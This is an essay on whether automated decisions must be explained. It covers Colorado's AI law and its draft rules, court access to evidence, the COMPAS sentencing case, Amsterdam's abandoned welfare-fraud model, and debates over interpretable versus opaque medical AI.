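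These provisions do not expressly require the employer to give reasons. The employer could describe the tool's role without explaining why the software ranked the applicant so low, as under the narrow reading of Article 86. But the human reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output.

The act deals with some of the gaps in evidence that can leave a European employer unable to explain a rejection. Developers must give the companies that use their tools the information reasonably necessary for these notices. Both must keep records for three years, and a developer's records must include version identifiers. Developers and employers may withhold trade secrets but must disclose that they are doing so.

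The act largely exempts many health-care providers and insurers because other rules cover them. A lender can rely on its federal credit notice if it adds anything else Colorado requires.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers employers, landlords, schools and banks across the state. Rejected applicants get no new right to sue, though they can still use existing laws against discrimination.

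### The dispute over the rules

The act left much of the detail to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January 2027. In August his office published a draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would restore the requirement to give reasons. Notices would have to state the principal reasons specifically, and a reference to internal standards or policies would not be enough. This wording closely follows Regulation B.

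If one of the reasons was a score or an inference about the person, the notice would have to disclose it and identify the data behind it. In one of the draft's examples, a tenant has to pay a larger deposit because software used her rental history and credit score to give her a risk score of 82 out of 100. The draft does not always require this much detail. It accepts "the applicant's health condition information" as a sufficiently specific reason, although someone who received it might not know which condition affected the decision.

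Under the August draft, a company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be breaking the law. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, warned employers that they would be unable to use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its supplier could not give the reasons for individual outputs. The draft would extend the CFPB's 2022 position from credit to jobs, housing and schools.

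It is unclear whether the attorney general has the power to do this. The act calls for rules that give people "meaningful and understandable information", but its list of what a notice must contain does not mention reasons, and the legislature had just removed them from the earlier law. But it is hard to usefully describe a ranking tool's role in a rejection without mentioning what lowered the applicant's rank.

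The department circulated a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology companies, banks and other businesses objected to the short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, pointed out that California's new rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027 and set very different thresholds for which systems they cover.

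Crenshaw (2026) stated the industry's case most fully in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. He asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and when the duties begin. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise was undefined and would not bind future enforcement. He also complained that the department had published no estimate of compliance costs. That complaint is fair, because without figures nobody can tell whether the rules are worth their cost or which ones are expensive.

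Businesses had called the 2024 act vague, and some now consider the rules too detailed. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, wanted less prescriptive notices that fit the existing federal ones. The term "materially influence" is still disputed. The October draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if it was about the person concerned, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter may agree with the software after judging the application independently, and companies would have less reason to pay for careful human review if the presumption applied anyway. However, a company can rebut the presumption with evidence of such a review. Asking the company for this evidence seems fair, since the applicant cannot know what the recruiter looked at.

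Crenshaw also argues that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates, so he would have companies disclose only the categories of data behind a score. But the act already exempts trade secrets, and federal law requires lenders to disclose the credit scores they use for refusals. His objection to naming every source of personal data is stronger, because a company that buys data from a broker may not know where the broker got it. He would require the company to name only its direct supplier, which would leave the applicant to trace an error back through the broker.

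The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, by contrast, asked for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the October hearing. Consumer groups had generally supported the 2024 act but wanted fewer exemptions, independent audits and stronger enforcement. The 2026 act gave them little of this, so the rules matter more to them.

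Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, people affected by an AI system should be able to obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind its output, but only as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. A Korean lender with an opaque model could argue that it had explained as much as it could. Under Regulation B, the same lender would have to find accurate reasons or stop using the model. The Korean wording allows for accurate models that nobody can explain, but gives companies less incentive to choose models they can explain.

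### Getting evidence in court

Someone who suspects that software discriminated against her can sue under older laws, but she needs evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, examined lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that many never get past the early stages because the other side holds the evidence. A court may refuse access to a company's system until the plaintiff shows why she needs it, but she may be unable to show this without access. They call this the "privatization of proof".

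It reports that in criminal trials involving TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence, courts refused to order the release of the source code in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed access. A California court was satisfied with published descriptions of the method, expert testimony and existing validation studies. A New Jersey court disagreed, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies offered in its support. The defence could also point to FST, a similar program whose source code had revealed a design choice that could overstate the likelihood of guilt. Nobody could have found this choice in FST's documentation, and experts had seen the code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release.

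Companies also argue that their software didn't make the decision. Two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it examined claims from Black customers more closely. To sue on behalf of a larger group, they have to identify a common policy. State Farm acknowledges using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools but maintains that individual employees decide how to handle claims. UnitedHealth likewise said that a model it used in decisions about care after a hospital stay was only a guide. Some legal claims against the company could proceed anyway, because its policies had promised patients that physicians would make those decisions.

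A notice like the one Colorado requires could help such plaintiffs, since it would contain the company's own account of what the software did. But it would rarely prove discrimination, because a single refusal doesn't show how the company treats other people.

Even plaintiffs who win access may struggle to use it, because they also need experts, computing power and suitable software. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against it, OpenAI let the plaintiffs' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours searching when the programs and search results on one machine disappeared, a loss for which each side blamed the other.

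Cen and colleagues propose that judges consider what a plaintiff is trying to prove and whether less sensitive access would serve the same purpose. A company that wants to keep its source code secret could let the plaintiff's expert test the system under supervision, or hand over its internal test results. Either could help a refused borrower more than a longer notice would. An expert could submit thousands of invented applications that differed only in the applicant's birthplace and compare the scores, without needing an explanation of any score.

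## Two public risk scores: a secret one in Wisconsin, an open one in Amsterdam

Courts and city governments also use scores to make decisions about people. Someone refused by one bank can try another, but defendants and welfare applicants usually can't choose which court or city government decides their case. A Wisconsin court relied partly on a score whose formula was a trade secret. Amsterdam later built a score that it opened to outsiders.

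### Eric Loomis and COMPAS

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's pre-sentencing report included an assessment by COMPAS, a program from the company Northpointe that estimates the risk of reoffending. COMPAS uses an interview and the person's criminal file to produce three risk scores from one to ten, for misconduct before trial, any new offence and violent offences. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. Loomis received a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

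Loomis could see his scores but not how COMPAS had calculated them. In *Brief of Defendant-Appellant*, his lawyer, Rosenberg (2015), argued that using COMPAS at sentencing violated Loomis's constitutional right to due process because he could not check whether the scores were accurate. Rosenberg also argued that the scores described a group of people with similar histories, whereas Loomis had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took his gender into account.

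In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously upheld the sentence. It pointed out that the report listed 21 questions with the answers given for Loomis, such as his twelve previous arrests, so he could have corrected any errors. He and the judge had seen the same assessment, and he could argue that other evidence contradicted it.

But checking the answers may not be enough. Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. A parole board refused to release him after COMPAS rated him high-risk. He discovered that one of the answers about him was wrong, but he couldn't prove that the error mattered without knowing how much weight the program gave that answer.

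Secrecy also made the dispute about gender harder to resolve. Loomis believed COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women. The court never established who was right. It held that taking gender into account made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

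Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to submit a brief, but the court refused without giving a reason, though Abrahamson wrote that it "needed all the help it could get."

### The court's warnings

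The ruling limits how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. The scores also cannot be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely be supervised in the community. A judge who considers them must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Any report that includes the scores must also warn the judge that:

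- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
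- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The developer of COMPAS said he had not designed it for sentencing, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) noted.

These warnings might make a judge more cautious, but he can't tell from them how far to discount a particular score. The requirement of independent reasons is more useful, since it gives the defendant a justification he can dispute. However, if those reasons fully support the sentence, the judge doesn't need the score, and if they don't, the score has affected the sentence in a way that nobody in court can examine. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That may be true, but it is a post-hoc explanation that nobody could test.

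Loomis then asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case. According to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, the federal government filed its views in May 2017. The Court declined the following month.

### Whether the secret formula predicted better

In 2016, Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with only four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. So there was already evidence against defending a secret or complicated formula by saying it predicts reoffending better than an open one.

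Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) made a better-known comparison in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They used the records of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica. The records included COMPAS scores and showed who had been arrested again within two years. Dressel and Farid wrote short descriptions of 1,000 of these defendants, giving their sex, age and criminal history, and paid people online to predict who would reoffend. Twenty people judged each defendant, and the majority's prediction was right 67 percent of the time. COMPAS was right for 65 percent of the same defendants. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was also right about 67 percent of the time on the full data.

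None of these results is impressive. About 45 percent of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 55 percent of the time. The volunteers' accuracy also depended on feedback. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but people did much worse than algorithms when they weren't told after each answer whether it was right. The effect of feedback doesn't change the comparison between COMPAS and the formula with two inputs.

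Dressel and Farid wrote that COMPAS could use up to 137 pieces of information about a person. Northpointe, by then called Equivant, replied that the risk score used only six. If so, the formula may have been hard to understand only because it was secret.

Rudin and her colleagues went further and wrote out a complete alternative. Their program, CORELS, searches for the best short list of rules, giving credit for accuracy and penalising length. It found this list in the Broward County data:

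1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was right in about two thirds of cases, much like COMPAS. Loomis, with twelve arrests, would probably have fallen under the third rule. The prediction would have been no more favorable, but he would have known the reason and could have argued that his arrests exaggerated the danger he posed. Anyone can also see that the list marks every man aged 18 to 20 as a risk, even one with no criminal record, but not every woman of that age. A court could then decide whether the law allows this.

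Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models. She argues that when data are limited and outcomes are hard to predict, many models will be about equally accurate, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She suggests that the law could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well interpretable ones do on the same task.

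The Broward County comparisons are now several years old, but later work partly supports Rudin. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) tested seven types of interpretable model against seven other common types on twenty tables of data and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented a neural network trained on millions of artificial tables. It clearly outperformed earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows, so opaque models may have regained an advantage on some data of this kind. Rudin's milder rule would show whether that is true of a particular court's records. Her case is harder to make for images and free text, where a single pixel or word means little alone. Some doctors also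 argue that accuracy can matter more than an explanation.

### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker checks each new welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators. The investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the first check. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their applications. It expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

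The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* investigated the project together. Their main article is available as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and the technical analysis is in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of interpretable model. It used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. For each input, the model learned a curve showing how many points each value adds or subtracts. It then combined the points into a risk score. This is similar to the lender's formula in the earlier example, except that a fifth address might add more points than a second. Smart Check flagged everyone who scored above 0.56 for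 investigation. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid inputs such as postcodes that could stand in for ethnicity.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that labelling them had required subjective judgement from its staff. If staff had wrongly found fault with one ethnic group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The city therefore first tested Smart Check on recent applications, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

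Lighthouse Reports published detailed results for the first version of the model, which can be restated as numbers per 1,000 applicants:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged for investigation | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

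The city wanted needless investigations to burden each group equally, so it compared how many applicants per 1,000 in each group the model wrongly flagged. By this measure, the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

Correcting one disparity can increase the other. Suppose the city had reduced the number of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 137, while still finding as many applications that needed investigation. Then 28 percent of the flags for non-Dutch applicants would have been wrong, compared with 40 percent for Dutch applicants. The gap would have grown from about 6 percentage points to 12. Lighthouse Reports found that this gap did grow substantially when the city corrected the model.

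A similar conflict lay behind a dispute about COMPAS. ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to have received high scores. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. If rates of recorded reoffending differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. Publishing the formula would not have settled which standard to use.

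Amsterdam corrected its model by changing how much each past case counted in training. The city gave more weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had been in order and less to those whose applications had needed investigation, and did the opposite for Western applicants. This made the model less likely to associate circumstances common among migrants with errors. In the next test, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at about the same rate. However, the gap between parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not tested for that.

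The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few authorities do before replacing people with software. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What happened in the pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check assessed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

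The published accounts of the test disagree. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the human check. If Lighthouse is right, the city could only compare the model with caseworkers' results on earlier applications, and those applicants may have differed from the ones in the test.

The journalists thought the model flagged too many people probably because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city could easily have fixed the threshold. The reversal of the bias was harder to explain, even though the model was interpretable. Its curves showed how it calculated each score, but not why its mistakes fell on women that summer.

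In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". Some staff had wanted about another year to improve the algorithm. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms used by Dutch authorities, now marks Smart Check as out of use.

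Openness let outsiders check the city's work in a way that was impossible with COMPAS. The journalists received the code and several versions of the model. They confirmed the original bias, applied definitions of fairness that the city had not chosen, and found the problem with parents. But data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual applicants' records, so the city ran their tests itself and sent back the totals, which they had to trust. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

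Amsterdam's openness did not persuade the people its model would assess. The city consulted the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, and removed age and several other inputs in response to its criticism. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. More safeguards might not have helped much. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which the prospect of a right to appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI.

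The city stopped the pilot and went back to caseworkers whose bias it had already measured. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. The city could have responded by correcting its caseworkers' bias too. It promised a report on the subject but has postponed it several times.

### Whether public power must give reasons

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, thought that no technical improvement could make Smart Check acceptable. He doubted that a city can legitimately use data about people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. This objection would apply even to a model that was accurate and fair by every statistical measure.

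In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues more generally that those who hold power over others must have the proper authority and follow proper procedures, however good the results. Members of the community must also be able to tell whether these conditions are met, which is impossible if officials cannot explain how they make decisions, including how they use computers. Lazar concludes that officials owe explanations to the whole political community. Vredenburgh's argument, by contrast, concerns the interests of the people institutions make decisions about.

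Published error rates would reveal a great deal about a system, as they did in Amsterdam, but they are not enough for the public to judge it, because a government can reach accurate decisions on grounds it has no right to use. The Wisconsin court accepted the use of gender in COMPAS because it improved accuracy, without knowing how gender affected the scores. Citizens who believe that gender should not affect a prison sentence need to know how the score uses it, as well as how often the score is right.

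In a 2026 essay, Ignacio Cofone illustrates the case for giving reasons with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of benefits fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt, and some into poverty, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The tax authority had used an algorithm to flag applications with a high risk of fraud. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that nationality was one of the risk factors, and that officials who reviewed the flagged applications received no information about why the risk was high. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that the authorities had also used the algorithm to pick out suspicious addresses for neighbourhood fraud checks.

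An explanation of the scores could have exposed the use of nationality much earlier. It would not have prevented all the harm, because the authorities also demanded that parents repay entire benefits over small paperwork mistakes. Officials applied that policy themselves, and parents needed a justification for it whether or not an algorithm had selected them.

Smart Check met Lazar's demand for explanation much better, but its authority was still questionable. The city had worked on the model for years before Amsterdam's elected council first heard of the pilot in March 2023, the month it was due to begin. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, felt the city was informing the council rather than asking for its approval. She thought elected politicians should have discussed whether the city ought to profile applicants at all.

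The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for more transparency about decisions of this kind. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warns that people often do not know that AI affects them and that it may be unclear why a system produced a result, both of which it says make harm more likely. The committee called for an AI bill, an independent regulator and prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. It also wanted transparency duties for everyone from developers to users, because developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

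For systems with significant effects on people, the committee would require organisations to disclose that they use AI and to provide a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", as Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law*. Taken literally, this would require organisations to explain a system's purpose, but not the reasons for an individual result. Such a notice would have told Loomis nothing new, because he already knew that the court had used COMPAS to assess his risk. It would be more useful to people who don't know that software flagged them.

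The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for automated decisions. Its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. The Dutch officials who reviewed flagged applications without knowing why they had been flagged are an example. The government had two months to reply, but the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

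## Medical AI that is accurate but cannot give its reasons

A biopsy or the course of an illness often shows whether a diagnosis was correct, so researchers can measure how often a medical AI system is right without knowing how it works. Nobody can check afterwards whether a judge who relied on a COMPAS score passed the right sentence. If a medical system is right more often than doctors are, refusing to use it may lead to avoidable deaths, which makes medicine the strongest case against requiring explanations.

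### London's argument

Doctors often learn that a treatment works long before anyone learns why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium, they are still uncertain how it steadies a patient's mood. The philosopher Alex London made this argument in 2019 in response to critics of opaque AI. He wrote that these critics expect medical experts to resemble structural engineers, who can justify a bridge's design from well-established knowledge of loads and materials.

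Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this theory was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of these people got cancer and died than in the control group.

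London added that doctors' judgement is often opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses draws on associations from years of practice. She may be unable to state them, and another doctor with the same training might decide differently.

London concluded that careful testing is what protects patients. If an opaque system detects more disease than an interpretable one, a hospital that insists on the interpretable one will leave some patients undiagnosed. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He also thought hospitals needed more than a good score to justify using a program, and he wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it had proved accurate, require trials against ordinary care, and have its accuracy rechecked as hospital conditions change.

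### Breast screening and difficult diagnoses

A Swedish trial came close to what London had asked for. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group without AI. In the other group, according to Lund University, the software marked suspicious findings for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it.

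Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening found 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without. In both groups it correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

The trial mainly tested whether screening with AI would miss more of the cancers that are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference may be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer with AI to 18 percent more. But that range rules out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance for treating AI screening as no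 worse.

Screening with AI would find cancer in about seven more of every hundred women who have breast cancer than screening without it. The software's marks show a radiologist where to look but not what makes the spot suspicious. London would say that a hospital should not give up those seven diagnoses to get an explanation. But the trial did not test an interpretable system, so it can't show that the gain depended on the system being opaque.

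Microsoft reported a much larger advantage for its system, MAI-DxO, in a more artificial test published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO runs several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and criticise one another's diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while general practitioners and general internists with access to reference materials managed 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. According to Park's *Better than a doctor* (2026), a South Korean news report, there were 304 hard cases, and doctors without reference materials solved 22 percent of them.

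The comparison favours the system because no specialists took part, although hospitals would normally refer such hard cases to them. Phoenix's *Microsoft launches AI medical diagnosis system* (2026), a Chinese report, makes this point and notes that much of the system's accuracy came from improvements in the underlying language models. The agents' discussion is in ordinary language, so a doctor could in principle look there for the system's reasons. But if the models account for most of the accuracy, the discussion may leave out much of what led to the diagnosis. The study was also a simulation, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that it did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft plans to study that at a hospital in Boston.

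### How a model came to rate asthma patients as low risk

The best-known reply to London's argument comes from a project, begun in the 1990s, to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. As Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), neural networks made the most accurate predictions. Given a random patient who died and a random patient who survived, a network tested on one set of data had an 86 percent chance of assigning the higher risk to the one who died. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, had a 77 percent chance.

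The researchers were also testing a less accurate program that produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

Suppose 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall. Among those with asthma, 20 in 100 would die with ordinary care, but only 6 in 100 do because hospitals put them all in intensive care. The records show who had asthma and who died, but not who received intensive care. A model trained on these records will correctly learn that asthma patients die less often. If a hospital then uses the model to decide whom to send home, it will send home patients with asthma and withhold the treatment that made their risk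 low.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. Researchers normally test a model on records held back from training, and in those records too, patients with asthma had received intensive care and survived. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, stresses that a model scores better on such a test by making this mistake. He adds that the same model would suit a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under existing care.

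Since the rule-based program had found the pattern, the neural networks had almost certainly learned it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, a network might have learned to send them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could fix the asthma problem by changing a single weight.

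Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a more accurate kind of interpretable model, from the same family as Amsterdam's Smart Check. The new model also gives points for a few pairs of inputs. If a patient's points add up to *s*, the predicted risk of death is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A typical patient's total is about −2.2, which means a risk of 10 percent. A fever above 41.5 °C adds at least one point, which would raise that patient's risk to at least about 23 percent.

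In this model, asthma has its own graph, which shows that asthma lowers the score. A doctor can then set its contribution to zero or make it positive. The graphs also showed lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and two opaque methods they tested on the same data, so in this case, as Rudin would expect, interpretability required little or no loss of accuracy.

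London draws a different lesson from the asthma case. In his view, the model correctly predicted who dies under existing care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. He would prevent this by testing systems for the exact decision they are meant to support. He also warns that readable models tempt people to mistake associations for causes.

His warning is fair. The graph for age shows the risk jumping at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may be due to retirement and the second to doctors treating patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out that the second was an artefact of the model. The asthma graph was useful because doctors already knew enough about asthma to see that something was wrong.

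However, London's remedy of testing the model for the decision to send patients home would have required the researchers to send some home on its advice, and patients with asthma might have died before the trial revealed the problem. The readable rule revealed it before the model had affected anyone. Someone who suspected a problem with asthma could also have found the error in a neural network by changing that entry in many records and watching the predictions. But an interpretable model can show errors that nobody thought to look for.

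### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

In the pneumonia project, researchers had time to study the whole model. A doctor on a ward usually sees a single prediction, perhaps with a post-hoc explanation, and has a few minutes to decide whether to believe it.

In a 2023 randomised study in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in this situation. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some patients, participants saw the prediction of an ordinary AI model. For others, they saw the prediction of a deliberately biased model, which might, for instance, give every patient over 80 a high probability of pneumonia. Half the participants also received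 explanations in the form of heat maps, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model's prediction. Without AI, participants were right 73 percent of the time.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

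The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary ones did good. Heat maps seemed to reduce the harm by about two points, but the difference could have been due to chance. The study gave little support to the hope that explanations would let clinicians spot a bad model.

Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions misled radiologists reading mammograms, however experienced they were. She also describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87 percent probability of malignancy and highlights part of the scan. When the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist cannot answer from the highlighting.

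Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews several experiments, including one on doctors' prescribing decisions, in which people received feature attributions or counterfactuals along with an AI system's output. The explanations brought little or no improvement. In some of these experiments, people who saw explanations were also no better at predicting what the system would do next, so the explanations had probably not helped them understand it. Buijsman therefore does not conclude that understanding is useless.

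This reading is reasonable, but it leaves less evidence in favor of explanations. Buijsman cites two studies, from 2023 and 2025, in which explanations did make people less likely to follow wrong advice. The researchers had designed these explanations for the task, to make the AI's answer easier to check. Such an explanation might point a radiologist to a measurement that she can repeat, which would help her check the answer even if the explanation did not faithfully describe the model's calculation.

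The *JAMA* study also tested only heat maps, whereas current systems can generate fluent written arguments for a diagnosis. These might give doctors more to check or make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

### When an accurate system does not improve decisions

Buijsman mainly disputes London's inference that a more accurate system will lead to better results for patients. A person usually makes the final decision, and she may ignore the system when it is right or follow it when it is wrong. In one experiment he describes, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with and without an AI system that was right 86 percent of the time. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without it and 53.9 percent with it. When they disagreed with the system, they usually kept their own answer.

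*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* answers the charge of lethal prejudice with a similar point. Clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one, and the more accurate system can't save lives if they don't use it. London could reply that doctors should then learn to trust good systems, but until they do, hospitals have to take their reluctance into account.

The objection applies much more to Microsoft's study than to the Swedish trial. Microsoft compared its system working alone with doctors working alone, so its figures do not show how often a doctor using the system would be right. The Swedish researchers measured how radiologists performed with the software, so their result already reflects any tendency to ignore it or rely on it too much. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system does lead to better outcomes in practice, outcomes are not a reason to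 avoid using it.

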